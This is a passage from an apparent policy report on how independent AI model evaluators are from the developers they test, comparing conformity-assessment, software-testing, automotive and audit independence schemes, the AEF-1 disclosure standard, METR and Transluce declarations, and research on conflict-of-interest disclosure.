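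The US government also has other dealings with the companies it tests. It had moved to ban Anthropic from federal business after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that an Anthropic co-founder was talking to the administration about an unreleased model at the same time. A company in that position might offer access in the hope of better treatment in its other dealings with the government, and an official might be tempted to use a test result as leverage. There is no evidence that either has happened, but neither temptation would arise if a university ran the tests.

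UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, says that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, and that they can be a "constructive partner" to developers. These two descriptions of the institute's role don't fit together perfectly, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that in 2024 the institute published results for five models without naming them. The institute did warn readers that the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

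### Who pays the independent evaluators

Much of the money available for AI testing comes from people with an interest in AI. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that questions about the field's independence "abound".

Commercial firms that rank models can also sell data, advice or private tests to the developers they rank. On an ordinary leaderboard, competition between customers limits how far this can bias the rankings, because moving one developer up means moving another down. Competition doesn't protect safety scores in the same way, because if a ranker makes its test easier, every developer's score rises and none of them has a reason to complain.

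The industry can influence what a ranker measures even without a sale. Artificial Analysis, a company best known for comparing models' ability and price, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, and marks models down for refusing harmless requests as well as for answering harmful ones. The company drew up an accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA, Microsoft and two dozen other organisations (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which the industry partners had identified as the most worrying.

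Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and it plans to cover them later. That's a sensible way to start, but for now a company's score doesn't fall if its chatbot manipulates users. The partners include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which release models of their own, and Scale and Mercor, which sell training data to developers. Scale also runs leaderboards, and Bansal and Maini were worried about companies that do both. These business interests don't show that any partner changed a score.

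Gray Swan, a security firm and another of the partners, tests the safety of new models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result, and they had produced 78 model reports by November 2026. Publishing every result makes it harder to favour a developer by hiding a bad score. But Gray Swan keeps the questions secret to prevent them from leaking into training data, so readers have to trust that the questions are good.

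Nonprofits avoid selling to developers, but their donors may own part of an AI company. In November 2026 Bak-Coleman mapped the links around the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluation. In the pattern he describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to start evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three kinds of organisation. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

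One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member organisation. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a research centre with effective altruist funding, and directed the AI programme at a charity that advises donors. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman allows that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern.

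He then applies METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to the whole group. The policy's test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all of a staff member's conflicts would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity funded by oil investors had set up the inspectors.

Bak-Coleman expected two replies: that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. Both have some force. A donor who has given shares away can't get richer from them, but a charity that holds the shares will have more to give evaluators when the AI company does well. He answers that individual intentions matter less than the structure, and that the public also has to see evaluators as independent.

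His map shows connections but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding, and it's hard to say which way they would bias one. A donor's shares might encourage leniency, while a donor's fear of AI might encourage alarm. Critics also disagree about the direction. Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims". *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a writer who takes those predictions seriously, argues that the work of METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute has ended up helping AI companies.

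A past job at an AI company is an equally ambiguous sign of an evaluator's independence. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI and was by her own account one of its most openly critical employees. According to TIME, she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would be impractical and undesirable.

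The shared donors and staff are a bigger problem when several evaluators agree, because a reader may count their opinions as separate. If METR, Transluce and Apollo Research all call a model safe, they are likely to share some blind spots, as colleagues inside one company do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. A fourth opinion from a university or a foreign government would add more than one from the same circle, if that evaluator could get enough access to form one.

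## The independence categories used by auditors, inspectors and safety assessors

Inspectors, software engineers, carmakers and accountants all have formal schemes for deciding how independent a tester is, or needs to be. Most are older than today's language models, but each can be used to classify an AI evaluator. The resulting grades don't agree very well, and a company's own safety team can get the top grade in one scheme and the bottom grade in another.

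### First, second and third parties

The terms "first-party" and "third-party" come from conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define them in the standard ISO/IEC 17000. In the current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a first-party assessment is one by whoever provides the product. A second-party assessment is by someone with a "user interest" in the product, such as a buyer. A third-party assessment is by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

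ISO bases the labels "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" partly on who controls the assessment, and warns against confusing them with the parties to a contract. If a consultant carries out a company's internal audits on its behalf and under its control, the audits are still first-party. Similarly, if an AI developer hires an outside firm, chooses its tests and approves its report, the assessment may be first-party, even if the developer calls it something else. AI researchers who call a contracted evaluation "second-party" are basing the label on the agreement with the developer.

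ISO's examples count investors in a product as first parties, and regulators and consumer groups as second parties because they represent the people who use the product. A charity that owned shares in Anthropic and tested Claude would probably be a first party. An evaluator that only accepted donations from that charity would not be, unless the charity also controlled its work, so these labels do little to settle the argument about shared donors.

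ISO also defines independence and impartiality separately. Independence is freedom from someone else's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. DeepSeek has no control over CAISI, for example, but that doesn't make CAISI impartial.

### Inspection bodies

Inspectors of items such as lifts, boilers and factories follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17020. Its 2012 edition sorted inspection bodies into three types. A type A body was independent of everyone involved. A type B body was a separate part of an organisation that designed, made or used the items, and it inspected only for that organisation. A type C body also belonged to such an organisation, but it didn't have to be a separate part and could inspect for outsiders too.

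ISO has merged types B and C into "type non-A", a change that ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) describes as reducing ambiguity. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, the new edition came out on 27 March 2026 and inspection bodies have three years to move to it. Types B and C will therefore remain in use for a while.

*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body NATA, reprints the new requirements. A type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, "or similar competitive items". The body may not be part of a legal entity that does any of this. It may not be linked to such an entity through shared owners, board appointees or managers, unless these have no influence on the result of an inspection. A contract also may not give such an entity control over the inspectors.

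The requirements for a non-A body are much looser. It needs safeguards that keep inspection separate from its other work, and the person who makes an item normally can't inspect it.

Hardly any AI evaluators would meet the type A rule against using "similar competitive items" if an accreditation body read it literally, because evaluators often use language models to grade answers or write code. An accreditation body would probably be more lenient. The rule makes sense for a firm that runs many boilers of one model and would lose money if an inspector condemned that model, but an evaluator who uses Claude to tidy up a spreadsheet has no comparable stake. Accenture is closer to the boiler owner, because part of its business depends on customers being willing to use AI.

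ISO's *Conformity assessment*, the final draft of the new edition, applies the same impartiality requirements to type A and non-A bodies, including a ban on paying inspectors in ways that influence their results. It also lets one body be type A for some inspections and non-A for others. Similarly, an AI evaluator could be independent of one company whose model it tests but not of another.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

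The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, breaks independence into parts instead of giving the tester a single label. Its standard IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and does what its users need. IEEE (2005) describes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the testers did not develop the software, and that they form their own understanding of the problem. They should use their own test tools, or check any shared tools for errors that could hide faults.
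- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the testing. It chooses what to test, how and when, and it can report its findings without the developers' approval or pressure from them.
- Financial independence means that an organisation independent of the developers controls the testing budget, so nobody can cut off the money halfway through.

IEEE then grades five common arrangements on each kind:

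| Form | Who does the testing | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Outside testers who report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
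| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

These grades come from the 2004 edition. IEEE has revised the standard several times since, and IEEE (2025) lists IEEE 1012-2024 as the current edition.

The word "embedded" means different things in AI evaluation and in the IEEE scheme. At Anthropic and OpenAI, embedded evaluators are outsiders, and people use the term to suggest unusually serious scrutiny. In the IEEE scheme, embedded evaluators are the developer's own staff and get the lowest grade for all three kinds of independence. The AI arrangement is closer to IEEE's integrated form, in which outsiders work alongside the developers. IEEE accepts some loss of technical independence in that form because the developers learn of faults sooner.

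According to IEEE, regulators and customers generally require the classical form for software whose failure could kill people, destroy a mission or cause very large losses. The internal form is for projects where the testers' knowledge of the system matters more than their objectivity.

NASA uses the same three kinds of independence. It requires independent testing of software for human space flight, projects costing over $1 billion, projects with significant radioactive material, and some others. According to NASA's *SWE-141*, the agency's own Independent Verification and Validation Facility does this testing, with money and managers separate from the project's. When NASA tests software it wrote itself, it is a first party by ISO's definitions, even though its testers may be thoroughly independent of the software's developers by IEEE's.

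NASA's arrangement has a weakness when the testing programme can't afford to cover a project that meets the criteria. The project then has to pay for independent testing itself or get a waiver. A project manager who pays the testers may also be able to put pressure on them, which financial independence is supposed to prevent.

### How carmakers match independence to danger

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, is more precise about when a company needs which degree of independence. Engineers rate hazards from A to D, according to how badly someone could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm. D is the most dangerous. For each safety check, the 2018 edition then sets one of these levels, or no requirement at all:

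- I0: the company should carry out the check, and if it does, someone other than the author of the work must do it.
- I1: the company must carry out the check, using someone other than the author.
- I2: the checker must also come from outside the author's team and have a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over release.

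The overall assessment of a system's safety has no requirement at rating A. The level is I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. Another department of the same carmaker can meet I3, as can an outside organisation.

The review of the hazard rating needs I3 whatever the rating is. This is sensible, because engineers who rate a hazard as A avoid much of the scrutiny that would follow a D. AI developers make a similar judgement when they decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. If they decide that it hasn't, they may not need the stronger safeguards in their own policies. By the carmakers' logic, that judgement should get the most independent reviewer, even when the developer concludes that the model is safe.

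### Threats and safeguards in financial auditing

Accountants don't give auditors a grade for independence. Either an audit firm is independent enough to sign off a client's accounts, or it has to turn down the job. To decide, the firm looks for threats to its independence and asks whether it can remove them or reduce them to an acceptable level. The international code of ethics for accountants describes five:

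- self-interest, where the auditor stands to gain or lose, for example by owning the client's shares
- self-review, where the auditor would be judging work that its own firm did
- advocacy, where the auditor has promoted the client's position, for instance to investors
- familiarity, where long service or friendship has made the auditor too sympathetic
- intimidation, where the client puts pressure on the auditor, perhaps by threatening to hire someone else

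All five threats could arise in AI evaluation. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back faces a self-interest threat, and a developer who hints that the invitation depends on the result adds an intimidation threat. Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers to monitor training, so it would face a self-review threat if OpenAI later asked it how well the monitoring worked. For the METR staff who work inside Anthropic, the familiarity threat will probably grow over the months, even if nobody does anything wrong.

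A safeguard has to match the threat. A firm can rotate its staff to deal with familiarity, and it can ask an uninvolved colleague to review a difficult judgement, but neither would help much if the whole firm depended on one client for its income. When a listed company or similar client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the international code asks the firm to consider an outside review before it issues its opinion. If this goes on for five years, the firm generally has to give up the client.

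AI evaluators would struggle to meet that standard. An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from its clients needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15% (100 / 7 ≈ 14.3), and there are only a handful of leading developers. It would need either clients beyond those developers or funding from someone other than the companies it tests.

Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if her judgement is free of influence. She is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would believe her judgement is free of influence. An auditor whose brother runs a client's finance department can't sign off that client's accounts, even if she is objective.

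The appearance of independence matters because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, and auditors can't reliably report it themselves, as the experiments by Moore and colleagues showed. Outsiders can at least check who owns the shares and who pays the fees. METR's conflict-of-interest policy applies the same idea through its question about what a reasonable outsider would think.

The weakness of the threats approach is that auditors mostly assess the threats to their own independence. US law is stricter and leaves less to their judgement. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars the auditors of listed companies from selling their audit clients:

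- bookkeeping
- the design of financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or human resources services
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

A ban can stop work that would have done no harm, and it doesn't cover threats that the rule-makers didn't think of. But anyone with the invoices can tell whether an auditor has broken it. A similar rule for AI would stop a firm from building a developer's safeguards and then evaluating them. It might also exclude some of the few people who understand those safeguards, which is a serious drawback while the field is so small.

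### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scheme specifically for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. The level rises as auditors see more, examine more of the company and rely less on its unverified claims.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess its risks more broadly. AAL-3 continues in this direction. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

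Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues want all developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, to start at AAL-1, and the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Even if every company followed this advice, a developer determined to hide something from its auditors might still succeed.

The levels measure how easily a company could fool its auditor. They don't measure whether the auditor would mind being fooled. Brundage and colleagues deal with independence separately, and want auditors at every level to be free from commercial and political influence. They call for:

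- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor
- cooling-off periods for people moving from the industry to auditing or back
- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit

It makes sense to grade access and independence separately, but a company might advertise its AAL-2 audit and let customers assume that the number also covers the auditor's independence.

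### Four evaluators under six schemes

Suppose four evaluators test the same unreleased model. The first is the developer's own safety team, a separate department with its own budget. The second is a contractor that the safety team hires and pays. The third is a nonprofit that works in the developer's offices and uses some of the developer's tools but takes no fee. The fourth is a government institute that runs its own tests under a voluntary agreement, and its government also buys the developer's models. The developer decides what the three outside evaluators can see and can ask them to remove confidential details from their reports.

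None of the schemes was designed for these cases, so some of the classifications below are judgement calls.

| Scheme | Own safety team | Paid contractor | Unpaid embedded nonprofit | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17000 | First-party | Third-party, or first-party if the developer controls its work | Third-party, with the same exception | Second-party |
| ISO/IEC 17020 (2026) | Non-A | Type A, if it has no stake in AI products and controls its findings | Type A, on the same conditions | Probably non-A |
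| IEEE 1012, technical | Conditional | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| IEEE 1012, managerial | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE 1012, financial | Conditional | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| ISO 26262 | I3, if the people who release the model have no authority over it | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Main threats in financial auditing | Self-interest, self-review, intimidation | Self-interest, intimidation | Familiarity, self-interest in future access | Advocacy, if the government promotes its own AI industry |
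| AI Assurance Levels | None, since it isn't an outside audit | Depends on access | Depends on access | Depends on access |

The schemes differ most in how they classify the safety team. It can meet I3, the highest level in ISO 26262, and still be a first party under ISO/IEC 17000. Both classifications are correct. I3 requires the checker to be independent of the department that did the work, and a separate safety department may meet that requirement. But I3 doesn't address interests common to the whole company, such as the share price, so the first-party label is the more useful warning in the case of AI developers.

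The government institute does well on financial and technical independence, but it isn't a third party in ISO's sense because the government is a customer. It probably isn't a Type A inspection body either, since inspectors and purchasers may answer to the same ministers. A reader might still reasonably trust it more than the contractor, because a customer who wants a safe product has a much less worrying stake in the result than the seller does.

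ISO gives the contractor and the nonprofit the same labels, so someone who knows only that both are "third-party" can't tell what would make each more independent. The contractor lacks financial independence, so it would help if someone other than the developer paid it. That wouldn't help the nonprofit, which already takes no fee. The nonprofit needs its own tools and perhaps some distance from the people it works beside.

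None of the evaluators in the four columns has full managerial independence, because none can both choose freely what to examine and report it without restriction. The arguments over access and redaction in autumn 2026 were largely about this. Replacing the developer's money with a grant or a government budget would not solve the problem.

Even a rigorous grade for managerial independence wouldn't guarantee that the public heard about a problem. IEEE wants testers to report freely to the programme's managers, who may keep the report private. According to NATA, inspectors must treat what they learn as confidential by default and tell the client in advance what they intend to make public. This works reasonably well when the client is a factory owner who wants to know whether a boiler is safe, but less well when the client built the AI model being tested and other people bear the risk. Financial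 auditing comes closer to what AI needs, because listed companies have to publish the auditor's opinion with their accounts.

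## Declaring relationships and conflicts of interest

An evaluator that can't cut its ties to a developer, such as money, shares, jobs or access, can at least declare them publicly. Readers can then discount a result they might otherwise have taken at face value. Declaring the ties doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic will still hope to after disclosing it.

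To adjust for an evaluator's financial tie to a developer, readers need to know how far the tie has moved the result, and in which direction. Suppose an evaluator with such a tie reports that a model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks. If readers knew that such evaluators tend to report scores 5 points too low, they could correct the figure to 35%. In practice nobody knows the size of the correction. The evaluator is unlikely to estimate it well, since the buyers' agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues badly underestimated their own bias.

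If hundreds of reports declared who paid for the evaluation and who could edit the text, researchers could eventually compare the results of evaluators with and without a particular tie.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so one of the evaluators that declares its ties under AEF-1 also leads the group behind it. The standard runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Its requirements on independence include these:

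- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

An evaluator that the developer controls therefore can't meet the standard. But if a rival of the developer owns shares in the evaluator, the evaluator only has to disclose this.

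The open letter on embedded evaluation came nine months later and also covered payment, access and publication. In it, the AI Evaluator Forum gave AEF-1 as an example of the terms it wanted standardised and enforced. METR included an AEF-1 checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce has promised to use the standard to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

### What METR declared about two evaluations of Anthropic

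METR's recent reports are examples of what an evaluator can declare. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a short assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, with a "note on independence". Its longer November report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, opened with a summary of the redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives further details of the terms for the November report.

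| | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's research speed (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | None, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data |
| Time | 10 business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible | Over eleven weeks, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| Main evidence | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus background on earlier models | About fifteen interviews with staff, and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use |
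| Control of the text | METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off the result | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that it had |

METR's September declaration says the evaluation was unpaid, but two other disclosures matter more. Anthropic could edit the summary, which also appeared in the company's own report on the model. METR also ran only a small number of tests itself, so a mistake in Anthropic's benchmark scores could have carried over into METR's conclusions. METR calls the evaluation independent, but strictly speaking it was a contracted evaluation that relied heavily on tests run by the developer. Readers can tell this only because METR declared its terms plainly.

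### Declarations that a computer can read

Anyone who wants to compare declarations across thousands of results needs them in a standard form. EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* is a crowdsourced database that stores AI evaluation results in a single format. Each record has an "evaluator_relationship" field with four permitted values: first_party, third_party, collaborative and other.

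One record describes a test of Grok 2, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | grok-2-1212 |
| Organisation reporting the result | Arcadia Impact |
| Type of source | evaluation_run |
| Evaluator's relationship | third_party |
| Test software | inspect_ai, version 0.3.87 |
| Benchmark | GAIA |
| Measure | accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
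| Score | 0.038 |

The field makes it easy to find every score that comes only from the company selling the model. But "third_party" could describe a university group with no ties to xAI, or a contractor whose report xAI paid for and edited. An embedded evaluator might reasonably choose either "third_party" or "collaborative". The format would be more useful with separate fields for payment, control of the text and who supplied the model.

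In *Review summary*, a reviewer of the draft format remarked that the same teams create and run most leaderboards, and asked what to record when a company such as OpenAI has made the model, the benchmark and the evaluation. One suggestion was to name the evaluator, the model's creator, the dataset's creator and whoever contributed the record, and let a computer find the overlaps.

Using names instead of labels seems like an improvement, because names are easier to check. But names still wouldn't reveal a payment between two separate organisations, such as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which became public late.

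### Conflict policies and cooling-off periods

A declaration covers one report, while a conflict policy covers how an organisation handles its ties in general. Under Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, the organisation refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits, and the organisation itself holds no shares in AI developers. Staff, board members and supervised contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report potential conflicts. Nobody who works for a developer can evaluate its systems, and neither can anyone who has a significant financial interest in it or whose spouse, partner or dependant has one.

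Transluce may accept money from developers, including for evaluations, but it must disclose this and require the developer to disclose it too. It had done no paid evaluations by the time of the update. It also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, OpenAI employees gave 6% of its revenue and Anthropic employees gave 32%, all as donations with no conditions.

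Those are large shares, and an evaluator with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer them. Still, Transluce is now assessing OpenAI after a year in which nearly a third of its income came from people at OpenAI's main rival. It's not obvious which way this would bias the work. The donors might like to see OpenAI criticised, but Transluce also has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. METR avoids this kind of conflict by declining donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

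A cooling-off period goes further than a declaration because it makes people wait between two jobs that would conflict. Under US law, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The wait makes it harder for a company to reward an auditor with a job, and it prevents the auditor's former colleagues from checking her work immediately after she moves.

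OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes both conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Making evaluators wait before they join a rival company protects OpenAI's secrets. Readers have much more interest in a wait before evaluators can take a job at OpenAI, because it protects the evaluators' judgement. However, some good researchers would refuse to do evaluations if a long wait closed off their next job.

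### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his map of the evaluators' ties to the industry, people involved in the forum's project pointed him to AEF-1. He read it and replied on 3 December 2026 that the standard was full of loopholes. He complained that nearly all of its 39 references were about AI and around a third were self-citations, although medical researchers have been writing about conflicts of interest for decades.

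The question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left last month, or has just finished a consulting contract, can truthfully answer "no". One of his examples is Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's checklist doesn't mention his time at OpenAI. Another is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

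Neither case is evidence of a biased finding, and a former employee may be harder on a company than a stranger would be. But it is easy to ask evaluators to disclose past ties. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper, and the standard disclosure form for medical journals covers the previous 36 months for most ties.

Bak-Coleman notes that one of the people who worked on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job there, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, because being in talks isn't the same as working for the company. METR evidently disclosed the talks even though that question didn't require it to, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report.

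That is to METR's credit, but it only shows that METR was more candid than the question required. Another evaluator could answer "No" and disclose nothing more. The conflict was also fairly serious. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so one person could have had a lot of influence on the findings, and somebody negotiating a salary with a company has an obvious reason not to annoy it. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less because of the conflict, and in this case many would.

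Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control of the evaluator by the developer under test but not by its competitors, so Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. He mentions Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but not to stop the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. US heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

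On family, AEF-1 mentions shares that belong to a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman's story about an evaluator named Andy is designed to fall outside this provision. Andy founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. His sister then offers him a job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

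A disclosure policy can't cover every relationship, though. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, bars reporters from covering a company where their spouse works but lets them write about its competitors if the article mentions the conflict. The outlet doesn't disclose friendships. AI evaluators work in a small field where many people know each other, so a list of all their friends at AI companies would be long and not very informative. A sibling's or parent's large shareholding in one of these companies is a much clearer conflict, and such cases are few enough to declare.

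Another objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with the conflict of interest created by an evaluator's hope of future access. Nearly every contracted evaluator has this conflict, so readers learn little from seeing it declared. It would be more informative to say whether the parties have discussed another evaluation and whether the developer is free to cancel it. Transluce has done some of this by announcing its plans for a second assessment at OpenAI.

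Finally, Bak-Coleman complains that donors can have stakes in AI companies without the evaluator disclosing them. Transluce's policy partly addresses this by counting gifts from developers' employees, but only if they were employees when they gave. If someone left OpenAI in March with $50 million of its shares and donated in April, the gift wouldn't count. An evaluator could close this gap by asking its biggest donors whether AI shares make up a large part of their wealth, and publishing the answers.

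The loopholes are mostly in AEF-1's specific questions, because it also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. An evaluator who took that requirement seriously would mention a job offer or a sister who runs the company. But people in a hurry answer only the specific questions, and a row of truthful "no" answers makes it look as if they have no conflicts. The medical journals' form has separate questions about grants, consulting fees, payments for lectures, travel, patents, shares and several other things, followed by a catch-all question. Bak-Coleman's complaint about length is weaker. He compares AEF-1's 19 pages with a policy of about one page from the medical editors, but the clauses he quotes take up only two of the 19.

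### Experiments on disclosure

Even a complete declaration may not protect readers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse. They asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in several jars, and paid them more for accurate guesses. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but each got advice from another volunteer who had examined the jars closely.

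Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In half of those cases, the guesser knew about the adviser's incentive.

| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

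Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest raised their average advice by $4.00. The guessers became more sceptical, and the gap between advice and guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02. This extra $2.67 of discounting was less than the rise in the advice, so their guesses still went up by $1.33. With disclosure, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse advice. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. An adviser may also feel that a little exaggeration is fair because the listener has been warned.

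In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. It probably matters little to someone reading an AI report at home, but may matter more to a board member who has to question an evaluator in person.

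Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down the incentive that would bias them. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved.

Experts who read declarations may ignore them, or may dismiss good evidence because of them. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at a medical journal with about 1,500 submitted papers, and found that telling reviewers about the authors' conflicts of interest made no real difference to their ratings. By contrast, when Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials, the doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the US government had. They marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones.

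### Better declarations in AI reports

The coin experiment is quite different from AI evaluation. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to lose, and they could name any figure they liked, while METR can't just raise a benchmark score. But an evaluator who feels that readers have been warned has more freedom in choosing words. "We found no serious problems" can describe many different results, so readers of a report with declared conflicts should put more weight on the data and less on the summary.

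The 2014 experiment suggests that declarations are most useful before the work starts, when an evaluator can still refuse the money or replace a member of the team. If a team member is in job talks with the developer, the best response is to take that person off the evaluation. If nobody else can do the work, the evaluator should declare the talks and state in the report which parts that person worked on.

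The questions should also be specific enough that an evaluator could mislead only by giving a false answer. An evaluator with a conflict of interest could truthfully answer no to "Do any staff work for the developer?" That is much harder with "Has anyone on the team worked for, been paid by or discussed a job with the developer or a competitor in the past four years?", which takes an honest evaluator a few extra minutes to answer.

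Developers should answer the same questions. They know which evaluators they have paid, tried to hire or thought of buying, and an evaluator is less likely to leave something out if the developer might disclose it.

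## Benchmark scores reported by developers and by outsiders

An evaluator's ties to a developer matter mostly because they may change what it reports. One way to check is to compare the score a developer publishes for its own model with the score an outsider gets on the same benchmark. The two can be far apart, but a large gap doesn't prove bias, because the outsider often has different software, a different budget or even a different version of the model.

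### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the creation of the math benchmark FrontierMath, but this came to light only when the company announced a record score on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The benchmark had looked like an outsider's test when Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians.

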